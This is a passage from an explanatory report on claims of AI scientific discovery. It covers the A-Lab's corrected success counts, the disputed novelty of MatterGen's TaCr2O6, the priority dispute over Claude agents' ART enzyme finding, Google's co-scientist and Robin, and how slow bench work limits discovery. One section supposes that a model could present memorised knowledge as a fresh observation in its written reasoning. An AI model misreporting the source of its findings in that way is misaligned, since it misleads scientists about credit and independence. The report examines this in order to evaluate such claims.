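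Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach was interesting enough for a leading journal. But she considered it better suited to molecules, because changing a molecule's composition usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way. In an inorganic solid, one element can replace another without changing the structure.

### What the correction changed

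Two years later the team withdrew part of its claim. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they rechecked the XRD patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive, because known compounds could produce similar patterns. They also removed Zn2Cr3FeO8, which they had included in the training data by mistake. Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, dates the correction to January 2026.

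The various totals are easy to confuse:

| Total | How it arises |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | The original count of what the A-Lab made |
| 43 of 58 | The 41, plus two that people obtained by regrinding and reheating |
| 40 of 57 | The 41 without Zn2Cr3FeO8 |
| 36 of 57 | The 40 without the four inconclusive cases |

The 36 products in the critics' table are a different group from the 36 in the corrected count. Leeman and colleagues started from the 43 products and left out seven in which the target made up less than half the weight. The corrected count covers targets that the A-Lab team could detect, and many of those samples contain prominent by-products.

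Dairaghi's description of the change as a 12% misattribution rate (5 out of 41) isn't quite right, since the team dropped one of the five because of its training data and could not decide about the other four. The automated reading's failure rate could be lower than 12%, or higher if the manual analysis missed something.

Szymanski and colleagues write that readers had misinterpreted their claim of novelty, and that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which defined its targets as new to the lab but added in the same sentence that, to the best of the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. The corrected version omits that figure and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

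"New to the platform" is still a useful property. If a laboratory makes a compound it has no recipe for, this is evidence that it can plan a synthesis instead of looking one up. But success is only weak evidence that the compound is new to science, since the platform's training data covers only part of what people have published.

The correction partly answers the objection about poor fits. Szymanski and colleagues refined every pattern by hand, looked for known compounds that could explain the peaks, and compared those explanations with the target. They report that none of the 36 patterns has a satisfactory fit without the target. The team was checking its own work, but referees reviewed the new analysis.

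The objection about disorder led to a broader definition of success, which now counts a synthesis if it produces the target in ordered or partially disordered form. The two sides can therefore agree about what a sample contains and still disagree about the result. If the MgTi2NiO6 sample is the known disordered compound, the A-Lab team would still count it as a success, while the critics would object that the material isn't new.

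The broader definition is reasonable for testing whether a laboratory can combine the right elements in the right structure, but it makes the test of the database's predictions less strict, because those predictions concern ordered crystals. Leeman and colleagues had already argued that the difference matters. In oxides, disorder can alter magnetic, electrical and catalytic behaviour, so a property calculated for the ordered crystal may not hold for the disordered material actually made.

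The composition of the crystals is also an open question. The A-Lab's diffractometer did not measure which elements each crystal contained, and the later analysis estimated the composition of suspected solid solutions from the spacing of their atoms. For K2TiCr(PO4)3, the critics found that a known potassium titanium phosphate mixed with chromium oxide would explain the diffraction pattern. Chemical analysis of the whole powder would detect chromium in either case, so resolving the question would require measuring individual grains, for example with an electron microscope that can identify elements.

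The correction also does not establish how many of the 36 compounds are new to science. The evidence is consistent with a few being new, but showing that any one of them is would require separate evidence for that compound, including proof of the feature that supposedly distinguishes it from known ones.

### What the loop learned

Whether or not its materials were new, the A-Lab did not need to learn from its own results to make most of them. Of the 36 confirmed targets, 30 came from the initial recipes, which the models had based on published procedures. The original figure was 35 of 41, so the five targets the team later dropped had all come from those recipes too.

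Active learning improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the initial recipes had not produced at all. ARROWS3 is based on the idea that solids tend to react two at a time. After a recipe fails, the program tries the same precursors at a temperature 300 °C lower to detect the substances that form along the way. It then raises the temperature in 100 °C increments and records which pairs react and what they make. It calculates how much energy each remaining reaction would release. Reactions that release little energy tend to be slow, so the program looks for precursors that avoid them.

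One of the A-Lab's routes to CaFe2P2O9, for example, first formed iron phosphate and calcium phosphate. Turning those into the target would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom, and the reaction stalled. ARROWS3 found a route through a different intermediate. Its final step released 77 millielectronvolts per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. CaFe2P2O9 is also the product whose identity the critics found most convincing. Other chemists had already reported the compound, so it wasn't new, but the A-Lab improved its own recipe by running experiments.

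The A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of solids during its runs. It could use this record to skip higher-temperature tests of any recipe that produced intermediates already known to fail. For some targets, this removed up to 80% of the possible recipes. The record might also help with compounds outside the original list, since the same pair of intermediates can form on the way to many products.

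The 88 reactions depend on the same automated XRD analysis as the other results. Szymanski and colleagues consider the software generally reliable at identifying the main substance in a sample but less conclusive about mixtures, and an interrupted reaction usually leaves a mixture. Misreading one could lead the program to reject a good recipe. A false reading above 50% would be worse for the target, because it would end the search. Dairaghi reports that the group has since published a method that refers ambiguous patterns to a human expert.

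Eleven of the A-Lab's 17 failures involved slow reactions, for which a chemist would normally regrind the powder or heat it for longer. ARROWS3 could not choose either of these. When people reground and reheated some of the failed samples, they obtained two more targets. As with Adam's missing kinases, the options that people had given the software limited what it could find.

Three other failures probably came from errors in the database. Every attempt to make La5Mn5O16 produced LaMnO3 instead. The Materials Project had calculated that LaMnO3 is highly unstable, although chemists have often made it. If the calculated energy of LaMnO3 is too high, La5Mn5O16 would look more stable than it is, and the A-Lab may have been trying to make a compound that cannot form under those conditions. The experiments exposed a probable error in the calculations, but published syntheses of LaMnO3 had already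 contradicted them.

### A similar dispute over MatterGen

A later claim by Microsoft ran into the same difficulty, even though its researchers had tried to guard against it. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) introduced MatterGen, a model that refines a random arrangement of atoms step by step into a crystal, optionally with properties the user requests. The researchers counted a crystal as new only if it matched nothing in a reference set of about 850,000 ordered structures and 118,000 disordered ones, and they wrote a program to compare ordered structures with disordered ones.

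As a proof of concept, they made one of MatterGen's designs, TaCr2O6, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. They had asked for a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals and measured 169, about 15% lower. They acknowledged that the sample was disordered. Microsoft describes TaCr2O6 on its website as a novel material.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that Microsoft's sample was a known material. In 1971, chemists first described a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and worked out its structure the following year. It has the same arrangement of atoms as the sample, although the published descriptions look different because one is rotated 90 degrees. The reference set that the researchers used to check for novelty included this oxide, and the training data contained three ordered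 versions of it.

In the target, TaCr2O6, a third of the metal atoms are tantalum, compared with half in the known oxide. When Juelsholt repeated the refinement with Microsoft's published data, tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms, which is closer to the known oxide than to the target. He traces the discrepancy to a setting in Microsoft's analysis that treated the atoms as still. Real atoms vibrate, which weakens some peaks, and a fit that leaves out the vibration can match the weaker peaks with the wrong proportions of the two metals.

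The amount of leftover chromium oxide is a rough check on both analyses. Zeni and colleagues put it at 2% of the sample by weight, and Juelsholt at 10%. If the starting mixture had two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom, as the formula requires, 10% chromium oxide would contain a quarter of the chromium. That would leave the main compound with 1.5 chromium atoms for each tantalum atom, so tantalum would make up 40% of its metal atoms. With only 2% left over, tantalum would make up about 34%. Each analysis is roughly consistent with itself, so choosing between them depends on which fit is better. Juelsholt's matches the measurements more closely and accounts for atomic vibration, but he had to guess at a correction for the instrument and accepts that his composition may also be wrong.

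Even if Microsoft's figure were correct, it would not settle whether the material was new. Tantalum and chromium form a solid solution over a wide range of proportions that includes both TaCr2O6 and the known oxide, so anyone could name endless compositions in that range that nobody has made. Juelsholt suggests counting a new one as important only if it involves an unexplored combination of elements or part of the range, or if its exact composition gives it better properties. TaCr2O6 meets neither condition, because chemists had already studied this range and the known oxide has a higher bulk modulus, 181 gigapascals.

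One compound is little evidence about the rest of MatterGen's output. Juelsholt looked through the other designs Microsoft had released and found no other previously reported compounds except some iron oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had flagged as probably disordered versions of known structures.

Methods simpler than generative AI also produce near-copies of known materials. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025), written by two co-authors of the A-Lab paper, compared four generative techniques with simpler methods. One of the simpler methods, swapping elements in known compounds, was better than the generative techniques at producing stable materials that counted as novel, but many of those materials closely resembled the compounds they came from.

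## How can anyone tell whether an AI's finding was already known?

To say that an AI has discovered something is to claim that the finding is true, that it is new, and that the AI reached it independently. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. The A-Lab dispute was about the first two, and part of it was over whether "novel" meant new to science or only new to the platform. Language models make the third a problem too. They are trained on much of the published literature and can often look up more as they work, so an idea that looks original may come from a paper in the training data or a hint in the instructions.

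Even when a finding is true and new, it matters whether the system reached it independently. A system that worked out an answer from raw data might do the same for a problem nobody has solved, but repeating somebody's draft doesn't show that ability.

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 raise these questions. In each, an AI system proposed something and people did the bench work. None was a fully closed loop, although laboratory results did go back to Robin, a drug-finding system.

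### How Claude found the ART enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude models had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria use some of them to sense invading viruses. The gene for such an enzyme often sits near a gene for a partner protein and a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA but doesn't use to make protein.

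The agents were looking for patterns in recorded data that nobody had read closely, as the Haverford model had done with old notebooks. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why such patterns go unnoticed in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Ordinary search software sorts DNA by features that people chose in advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody thought to include. An expert reading the DNA might notice them, but no expert can read billions of sequences. The team wanted to see whether language models could find them at that scale.

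Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes a search by AI agents whose one brief was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions, which news reports described as "950 agents". The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

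An agent found ART while following a side lead. It was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before writing its report, according to Constantin, it counted the copies and checked whether any known system or published paper matched the pattern.

The system has three parts: the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Each unit is about 200 nucleotides (letters of genetic code) long. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, an array stores short guide sequences, and RNA copies of them direct an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. Unlike CRISPR arrays, ART arrays have no *cas* genes nearby.

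### What the experiments showed

Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria support this finding. Fifteen minutes after infection, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA. The phage probably has a use for RNAs it makes so early and in such quantity, but the measurement doesn't show what that use is.

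Yoon and colleagues suggest that the short RNAs direct the enzyme, much as guide RNAs direct CRISPR enzymes. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on these RNAs. Nobody knows what ART does for the phage, and no experiment has shown that it can edit genes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless wrote on the day of the announcement that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary.

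The evidence is uneven. Anyone with the sequences can check that the repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene, and another laboratory with the phage could repeat the RNA measurements. The proposed link to gene editing is a guess based on the layout and on the few known systems with similar features. According to Anthropic, all of those systems can cut, copy or paste DNA.

### Who found it first?

Part of the system was already in print. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described the reverse transcriptase in a giant phage called MarsHill, along with a non-coding region next to it. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, but credits Claude with noticing the repeats and connecting them with the enzyme and the partner gene.

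Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, also disputes that claim. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Irish Times, reports that he and his colleagues had studied the enzymes and their associated molecules for four years. They called the systems "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages that carry them. They had not published the work, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript with Claude while using it for writing and other tasks.

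The four years cover the work as a whole, but Mestre dates the part that overlaps with Anthropic's claim, the array and the associated protein, to more than a year before the announcement.

| Date | Event | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A paper describes the MarsHill enzyme and the non-coding region beside it | Yes |
| 2022 | Mestre first comes across the enzymes in jumbo phages | Only from his records |
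| 2022 | Other researchers record the RNA made during a jumbo phage infection | Yes, the data are public |
| 2023 | ReNegade Therapeutics files a patent covering the enzymes, with Mestre as a co-inventor | Yes, if the application is public |
| By about September 2025 | Mestre's group identifies the array and the associated protein, by his account | Only from his records |
| September 2026 | Anthropic announces ART | Yes |

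Mestre also said that Claude's method resembled his group's. Claude had retrieved the 2022 infection data and found high levels of the array's RNA. Mestre's group had analysed the same data a year earlier and had shared that unpublished analysis with Claude. He doubted that the agents could have found such rare systems so quickly without help, because the systems' RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence.

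Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the ART system. It also denied training Claude on any user transcripts, and said that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Its reply and Mestre's account could both be true, because he doesn't claim to have published the array.

He first told The New York Times that he worried Anthropic had used his information to train later models. He later told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic took his work, and that he now thought it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the preprint appeared on the server bioRxiv on 11 October. Posting it there makes the work easier for biologists to find and discuss, but it is not peer review and does not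 settle who was first.

### What public evidence can settle

The evidence that Mestre's group knew about these systems is fairly good. Reporters at The New York Times examined messages, figures and other material documenting his research and his conversations with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told them that he and others had been talking with Mestre about the systems for years. His comment is weaker evidence that the group knew about the repeats, because he didn't specify that they had discussed them. If Mestre releases dated drafts, other biologists could compare them with Anthropic's report feature by feature.

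If the drafts do describe the array and its partner gene, someone had already observed ART, so it was not new to science in the strict sense. It would still have been new to the published record. A biologist with no contact with Mestre's circle would have learned something from Anthropic's announcement that she couldn't have looked up.

The patent filing has had too little attention. Patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after the first filing, so anyone should be able to check whether this one mentions the repeats or only lists the enzymes. If it describes the whole system, Anthropic's statement that it knew of no published description would reflect a gap in its search. If it covers only the enzymes, it adds little to the 2021 paper.

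No one can tell from public evidence whether Mestre's drafts reached the model. Outsiders have Anthropic's denial but cannot search its training data, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nothing so far establishes that Anthropic used his work. An independent auditor with access could search the data for his sequences or the word "jumbotron". Finding either would be strong evidence of a leak, but a search that found neither would be weaker evidence against one, since the same information can appear in other words.

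Researchers can also learn of a finding by word of mouth. Shipman said that many researchers know about these systems, so Anthropic's biologists could in principle have heard of them without seeing any transcript. There is no evidence that they did, but the company's statement, as the newspapers quote it, covers publications and user transcripts, not conversations between colleagues.

The strongest evidence that Claude noticed the array for itself is the record of the agents' work. Yoon and colleagues report that in the session transcripts an agent examines the DNA directly and recognises the repeats. They also trace this behaviour to particular signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. The agent therefore probably detected the pattern in the sequence itself. The evidence is weaker on why the agent was looking at that stretch of DNA and why it thought the repeats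 worth reporting, and earlier knowledge could have affected either.

People shaped the search as well. Anthropic emphasises in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". The New York Times reports that they supplied five examples of reverse transcriptases and did not publish the precise prompts. The examples would have been a considerable hint if one came from a jumbo phage, but would have revealed little if all five were familiar bacterial enzymes. The team also works on training Claude in biology, so its members' sense of what is interesting may have influenced the model before the search began. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He considers such AI systems very good at grunt work when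 experts direct them.

Finkelstein's description seems to understate the agents' contribution a little. Nobody has produced evidence that a person told the agents to look for an array, and picking out an unlisted feature is more than grunt work. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London similarly says the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting. But people chose the enzyme family, read the 19 reports, and did the bench work that followed.

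### Google's co-scientist and the missing tails

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested an AI system on a question whose answer they had not published. They study pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and spread by using phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage particle has a head, which holds its DNA, and usually a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. These pieces of DNA, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, make their own heads but no tails. A tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so the presence of nearly identical islands in different species was puzzling.

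In early 2025 the team gave this puzzle to Google's AI co-scientist, a set of agents built on the company's Gemini model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Within about two days it returned a short list of hypotheses. The top one was that the islands spread by using tails from a range of phages, which matched what the team had found in years of experiments. The islands' heads leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside, from phages that infect other species.

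Evidence independent of the AI therefore showed that the finding was true. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

How much the system contributed depends on what was already in print. In 2023 Penadés and colleagues published a paper showing that these islands take phage tails to spread, and the system had that paper as background material. At the time, the team assumed that an island took its tail from a phage infecting the same cell. The unpublished part was that tails could come from outside the cell, including from phages of other species. Penadés told New Scientist that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

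Much as Swanson did with fish oil, the co-scientist drew a conclusion that the people nearest to the problem had been slow to draw from published facts, perhaps because it did not share their assumption about where the tails came from. The question also helped, because someone who has just read that the islands need a borrowed tail has few answers to consider when asked how they cross between species.

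A single success is also hard to interpret statistically. If a list of five hypotheses contains the right one, a random ranking would put it first one time in five. Getting the right answer onto the list is more impressive, but measuring how often the system does that would take many unpublished results from many laboratories.

### Robin and a drug for the ageing eye

The research organisation FutureHouse applied its system Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss in older people. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Ali Essam Ghareeb and colleagues published the work in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, after a preprint the year before. Two of Robin's agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature. A third, Finch, analyses laboratory data and can suggest follow-up experiments.

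A layer of cells behind the retina clears away waste from the light-sensing cells, and this layer deteriorates in the disease. Based on its reading, Robin proposed looking for drugs that make the cells in this layer take up more waste. People tested the drugs it suggested on cultured cells. One that worked, Y-27632, blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin used these results to suggest more drugs, including ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which increased uptake more strongly. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment to measure gene activity, which showed an increase in ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

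Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine wrote in an accompanying commentary that such systems close the loop between generating hypotheses and analysing experimental data. That describes the software fairly, as the first results changed what Robin proposed next. But people ran every experiment and passed the data back, so the cycle was only partly automatic.

The experiments support the claim that ripasudil increases waste uptake in these cells. Only a trial in patients could show whether it slows the disease, which develops over years in an eye with many other kinds of cell.

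Ghareeb and colleagues claimed in the preprint that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor, for dry macular degeneration. Doctors in Japan already used ripasudil eye drops for glaucoma. In 2015, Zandi and colleagues reported in *Cell Reports* that blocking one form of ROCK reduced abnormal blood vessel growth in a mouse model of wet macular degeneration. So even if using ripasudil for the dry form was a new idea, treating macular degeneration with ROCK inhibitors was not.

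Almost any suggestion is new if it is described narrowly enough. Anyone can name a tantalum-chromium composition that nobody has made, for example. A more useful measure is how much of the reasoning was missing from the earlier work. Once Y-27632 had worked, a pharmacologist would naturally try ripasudil, a related drug that doctors already put in people's eyes. The decision to look at waste uptake and the test results that pointed to ROCK probably contributed more than the choice of ripasudil.

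Independence also means something different for Robin than for ART. Robin was supposed to read the literature, so finding a source for part of its idea would not count against it. Prior work would be a problem only if a paper had already proposed the whole idea and Robin, or its developers, presented it as original.

### Searching the record

A search of papers, patents and theses can show that a finding was already known, but failing to find an earlier description doesn't prove that the finding is new.

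A search can miss earlier work because people use different words for the same thing. No earlier paper would mention "array-associated reverse transcriptases", because Anthropic coined the name. Mestre's group wrote about jumbotrons, and the 2021 paper described a retron-type enzyme (retrons are a known family of bacterial reverse transcriptases) beside a non-coding region. Searching for the DNA sequence avoids this problem, but may miss sequences that appear only in a patent's attachments or a thesis's appendix. Universities sometimes keep theses closed for years, and no search can find an unpublished draft on someone's computer.

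An AI agent's search may look complete when it isn't. Luebbert, who builds tools for tracking viral outbreaks, describes a test in which agents had to answer 120 queries by retrieving virus sequences from a public database. People had worked out the correct number of results for each query. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3% across systems, and newer models generally did better. The agents often stopped partway through a large set of results or applied a filter wrongly.

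Small gaps in the retrieved data could change the result substantially. In one run, a set of Ebola sequences looked plausible but contained none from Guinea, which moved the estimated start of the 2014 outbreak from January to April. Another run's set put the start in 1922. When the agents could call a purpose-built retrieval program, accuracy rose above 90% for every system. This suggests that a novelty search should use fixed, repeatable software to collect the records and leave the model to read them. An agent's report that it searched the literature and found nothing is weak evidence of novelty unless the agent also records where it looked.

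### Training dates, prompts and sources

A model can't have learned a finding from a publication that appeared after its training data ends, so the training cut-off is a useful check on independence, and it is easy to apply if the developer discloses the date. The check helps little with ART because the important sources are older than the model. The 2021 paper and the 2022 infection data were public long before the search, and Mestre had shared his drafts over several years.

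A cut-off date also covers only what the model learned in training. The ART agents searched the literature during their work, the co-scientist had the 2023 paper in its context, and Robin depends on literature search. For systems like these, one needs a list of everything they retrieved, with dates. Developers also often train a model further after the cut-off date of its main training data, which can add newer information.

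Publishing the prompts and retrieved sources would reveal the hints people gave. For ART, this would mean releasing the research brief, the five example enzymes and the full session records. It would also help to know whether the team tried other briefs first. If researchers revise a prompt until the output looks interesting, the final prompt contains some of their judgement, even when it seems like a general instruction.

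Even full disclosure of the prompts does not reveal what a model learned in training, and an agent's written account of its reasoning is not a complete record of what produced its answer. If a model retains some information about an array from a paper in its training data, it might inspect that stretch of DNA and then describe the repeats as a new observation. Evidence from inside the model could help, although Yoon and colleagues' evidence so far concerns how the model detects repeats in general.

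### Running the search again

Repeated runs show how reliably a system reaches a finding. In Luebbert's test, an Ebola query had 266 correct sequences. Given the same prompt each time, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106 in one run, 15 in another and 5 in a third. That model is much older than Mythos 5, but results are likely to vary in any search where agents choose their own side paths.

Suppose a team reruns a successful search ten times and never finds the pattern again. If each run had a 10% chance of finding it, all ten would miss about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With a 26% chance, all ten would miss only about 5% of the time. Ten misses would therefore suggest that the true rate is probably below about a quarter, but the team couldn't tell whether the method works one time in ten or succeeded once by luck.

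A low rate would not make the original finding false, because the repeats would still be in the DNA and people could still check them. For a laboratory that can run many searches, one success in twenty might be worthwhile. But a low rate would mean that the agents usually miss an array that is there, so their failure to find anything unusual in another enzyme family would be little evidence that the family contains nothing unusual.

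Repeated misses count only slightly against memorisation. We might expect a model that had memorised the answer to return to it in most runs, but models recall rare facts unreliably, so a faint memory could produce the same mixture of hits and misses as a lucky observation.

Changing one input between runs is more informative than repeating the same run. A team could give the co-scientist the same puzzle without the 2023 paper and see how often it still suggests borrowed tails. If the success rate fell sharply, the system had relied heavily on the paper. If the rate stayed the same, either the system didn't need the paper or it had already learned the contents in training, and the team would need a model trained before 2023 to tell which.

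### Questions with withheld answers

The Imperial College test is the best of the three cases for judging independence, because the researchers had the answer and the public did not. In a larger version, researchers could collect unpublished results from many laboratories, put the questions to several systems, and compare the systems' suggestions with the results before publication. Independent biologists could list plausible wrong answers beforehand, so that a lucky choice from a short list would not count as insight.

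Such a test is hard to keep uncontaminated. The published background may contain most of the answer, as it did with the phage tails. The person who writes the question knows the result and may hint at it in the wording. Results also leak through talks, patents and the software researchers use every day. Mestre's case illustrates this last risk, whatever happened to his drafts, and Finkelstein expects that many scientists will now think twice before entering unpublished results into these tools. Each question also works only once, because after publication the answer can enter the next model's training data.

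The test requires a withheld answer that someone already knows, so it can measure only how often a system reaches conclusions that some group of people has already reached. A good score would be a reason to take the system's other suggestions seriously, but the test can't confirm a suggestion when nobody yet knows the answer.

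## How much does the speed of physical work limit discovery?

Software can propose a thousand experiments in minutes, but the results may take hours or years, and a faster model does little to shorten the wait.

### Throughput and rounds

Developers of robotic laboratories often describe their speed by throughput, the number of experiments completed per unit of time.

| Laboratory | Experiments | Time | Average rate |
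|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab (inorganic powders) | 353 recipes | 17 days | about 21 a day |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo (protein-making mixtures) | over 36,000 mixtures | 6 months | about 200 a day |
| PoLARIS (nanoplatelets) | 120 recipes | 12 hours | 10 an hour |

These rates are a poor guide to how fast each laboratory learns. An A-Lab experiment includes four hours of heating, while a PoLARIS experiment only requires sending a droplet through a tube. The rates also don't show how often results could affect later choices. The GPT-5 study had six rounds, so laboratory results could change the designs only five times in six months. OpenAI describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science, and by that standard the study was slow, because its last three rounds took about two months, or nearly three weeks each.

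A simple search shows what rounds are worth. Suppose a material breaks down above some unknown temperature, and a laboratory wants to know which of 64 equal intervals contains that temperature. Each test shows whether the material survives at one setting. If the tests in each round divide the remaining range evenly, the laboratory needs the following numbers:

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests |
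|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |

A laboratory that can run 63 tests at once will finish soonest with a single batch, but this uses about ten times as much material as working in six rounds. If the laboratory can run only three tests at a time, a fixed plan of 63 tests takes 21 runs, while a plan revised after every run takes three. Short rounds are most useful when capacity is small or each test is expensive. Real measurements are noisy and usually involve several variables, so the advantage will often be smaller than in this example.

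Short rounds also help only if the software uses the results. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results they gave to language-model agents. The agents often chose the same experiments, and more rounds would only add delay for an agent that ignores its results.

Choosing a batch size is an unsolved problem. McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress (2026), in *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators*, ask whether their robotic platform at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology should start 8, 16 or 24 samples at a time. A larger batch produces data faster, but the software has to choose the later samples with less information. With a smaller batch, the software can use the results to choose the next batch sooner. They suspect that the best size changes as a campaign progresses.

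### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose one cycle of research takes two days of thought and eight days of bench work. If the thought became instant, the cycle would take eight days instead of ten, which is 1.25 times as fast. Halving the bench time alone would help more, cutting the cycle to six days, or about 1.7 times as fast. Doing both would cut it to four days, or 2.5 times as fast.

In general, if one part of the cycle takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

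1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the example, thinking takes up 20% of the time (p = 0.2), so speeding it up can't make the whole process more than 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast.

*Athanor* (2026) measured how AI agents spent their time while running experiments on training language models. Of about 416 hours of agent time, 3.6% went to reasoning and 87% to waiting for jobs to finish. Instant reasoning would have made the campaign only about 4% faster. Faster processors could have shortened the wait because the experiments were computations, but a laboratory has no equivalent way to speed up a sample that needs a day to dry.

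Amdahl's law limits how much time faster thinking can save, but better thinking can reduce the number of cycles. If better choices cut a campaign from six cycles to three, it takes half as long, however slow the bench work is.

The arithmetic also assumes that the experiment pauses while the software computes, which isn't always true. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) point out that a chemical process keeps running during the computation. They cite a reaction that the equipment must stop after 35 seconds. If the model's output arrives too late, the laboratory has to carry out a preset action, such as rejecting the sample.

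One test of how slow reasoning affects experiments used 1,200 simulated decisions to accept or reject a sample. Claude Haiku 5.5 could answer directly or reason first. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the reasoned answers that arrived late would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time, had they met the deadline, because the model tended to take longer over cases where its answer mattered more. Reasoning first delivered less than half the value of answering directly, although a smaller repeat did not confirm that ranking. The decisions were artificial, but they show how slow reasoning can reduce the value of decisions even when it takes up a tiny share of an experimental campaign.

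People can be the slow step too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's report on a November 2024 workshop in Denver describes a critical mismatch between the speed of human decisions and the speed of modern instruments. If an instrument produces a result every minute and a scientist checks the results once a day, automating the decision could make the cycle much faster.

### What fills the bench time

McDannald and colleagues list the time for each step in making a metal–organic framework, a porous crystal of metal atoms joined by carbon-based links.

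| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Dispense the ingredients | 1 minute |
| Heat the mixture until it reacts | 30 minutes to 48 hours |
| Spin the sample in a centrifuge | 1 hour |
| Remove the old solvent | 1 minute |
| Add fresh solvent | 1 minute |
| Break up the solid with sound waves | 20 minutes |
| Leave the sample to stand | 24 hours |
| Dry it | 24 hours |

A sample that reacts for 12 hours and goes through one wash takes just over 60 hours, and each extra wash adds another day. The robot arm spends only about four minutes of that time handling liquids, plus the time to move the vial, so a faster arm would hardly change the total.

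Samples also wait for each other. Each heating block holds four vials at a single temperature. Because pressure builds up inside the vials, the whole block must cool before the arm can safely remove any of them, and the block has no active cooling. The centrifuge holds six vials and can't take a new one while it is spinning. Most measurements happen on separate instruments in batches of up to 16, and McDannald and colleagues expect those results to take about a day even when everything works well.

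In biology, growing cells takes up much of the time. Adam's yeast experiments typically ran for four days, and the later Chalmers system grew its cultures for 20 hours.

A lack of fresh supplies can stop a machine that is otherwise ready to run. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) describe one of their own reactors, which could run for a month without cleaning. But one of its ingredients went bad within two days, so somebody had to keep making more.

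Equipment also breaks down. Barazandeh and colleagues cite an autonomous materials laboratory where up to 22% of tasks of one type raised an error. In another laboratory, a mobile robot's developers discarded 11 of 688 results because of workflow errors or a faulty vial seal.

Throughput figures also usually leave out the time it takes to build the laboratory. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) regard this as the main obstacle to expanding automated research, because a new question often needs equipment or procedures that the existing platform lacks. Specialists must then connect the hardware and write the software. If they spend six months on a set-up for a two-week campaign, doubling the speed of the robots saves one week out of 28.

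### How much faster is a closed loop?

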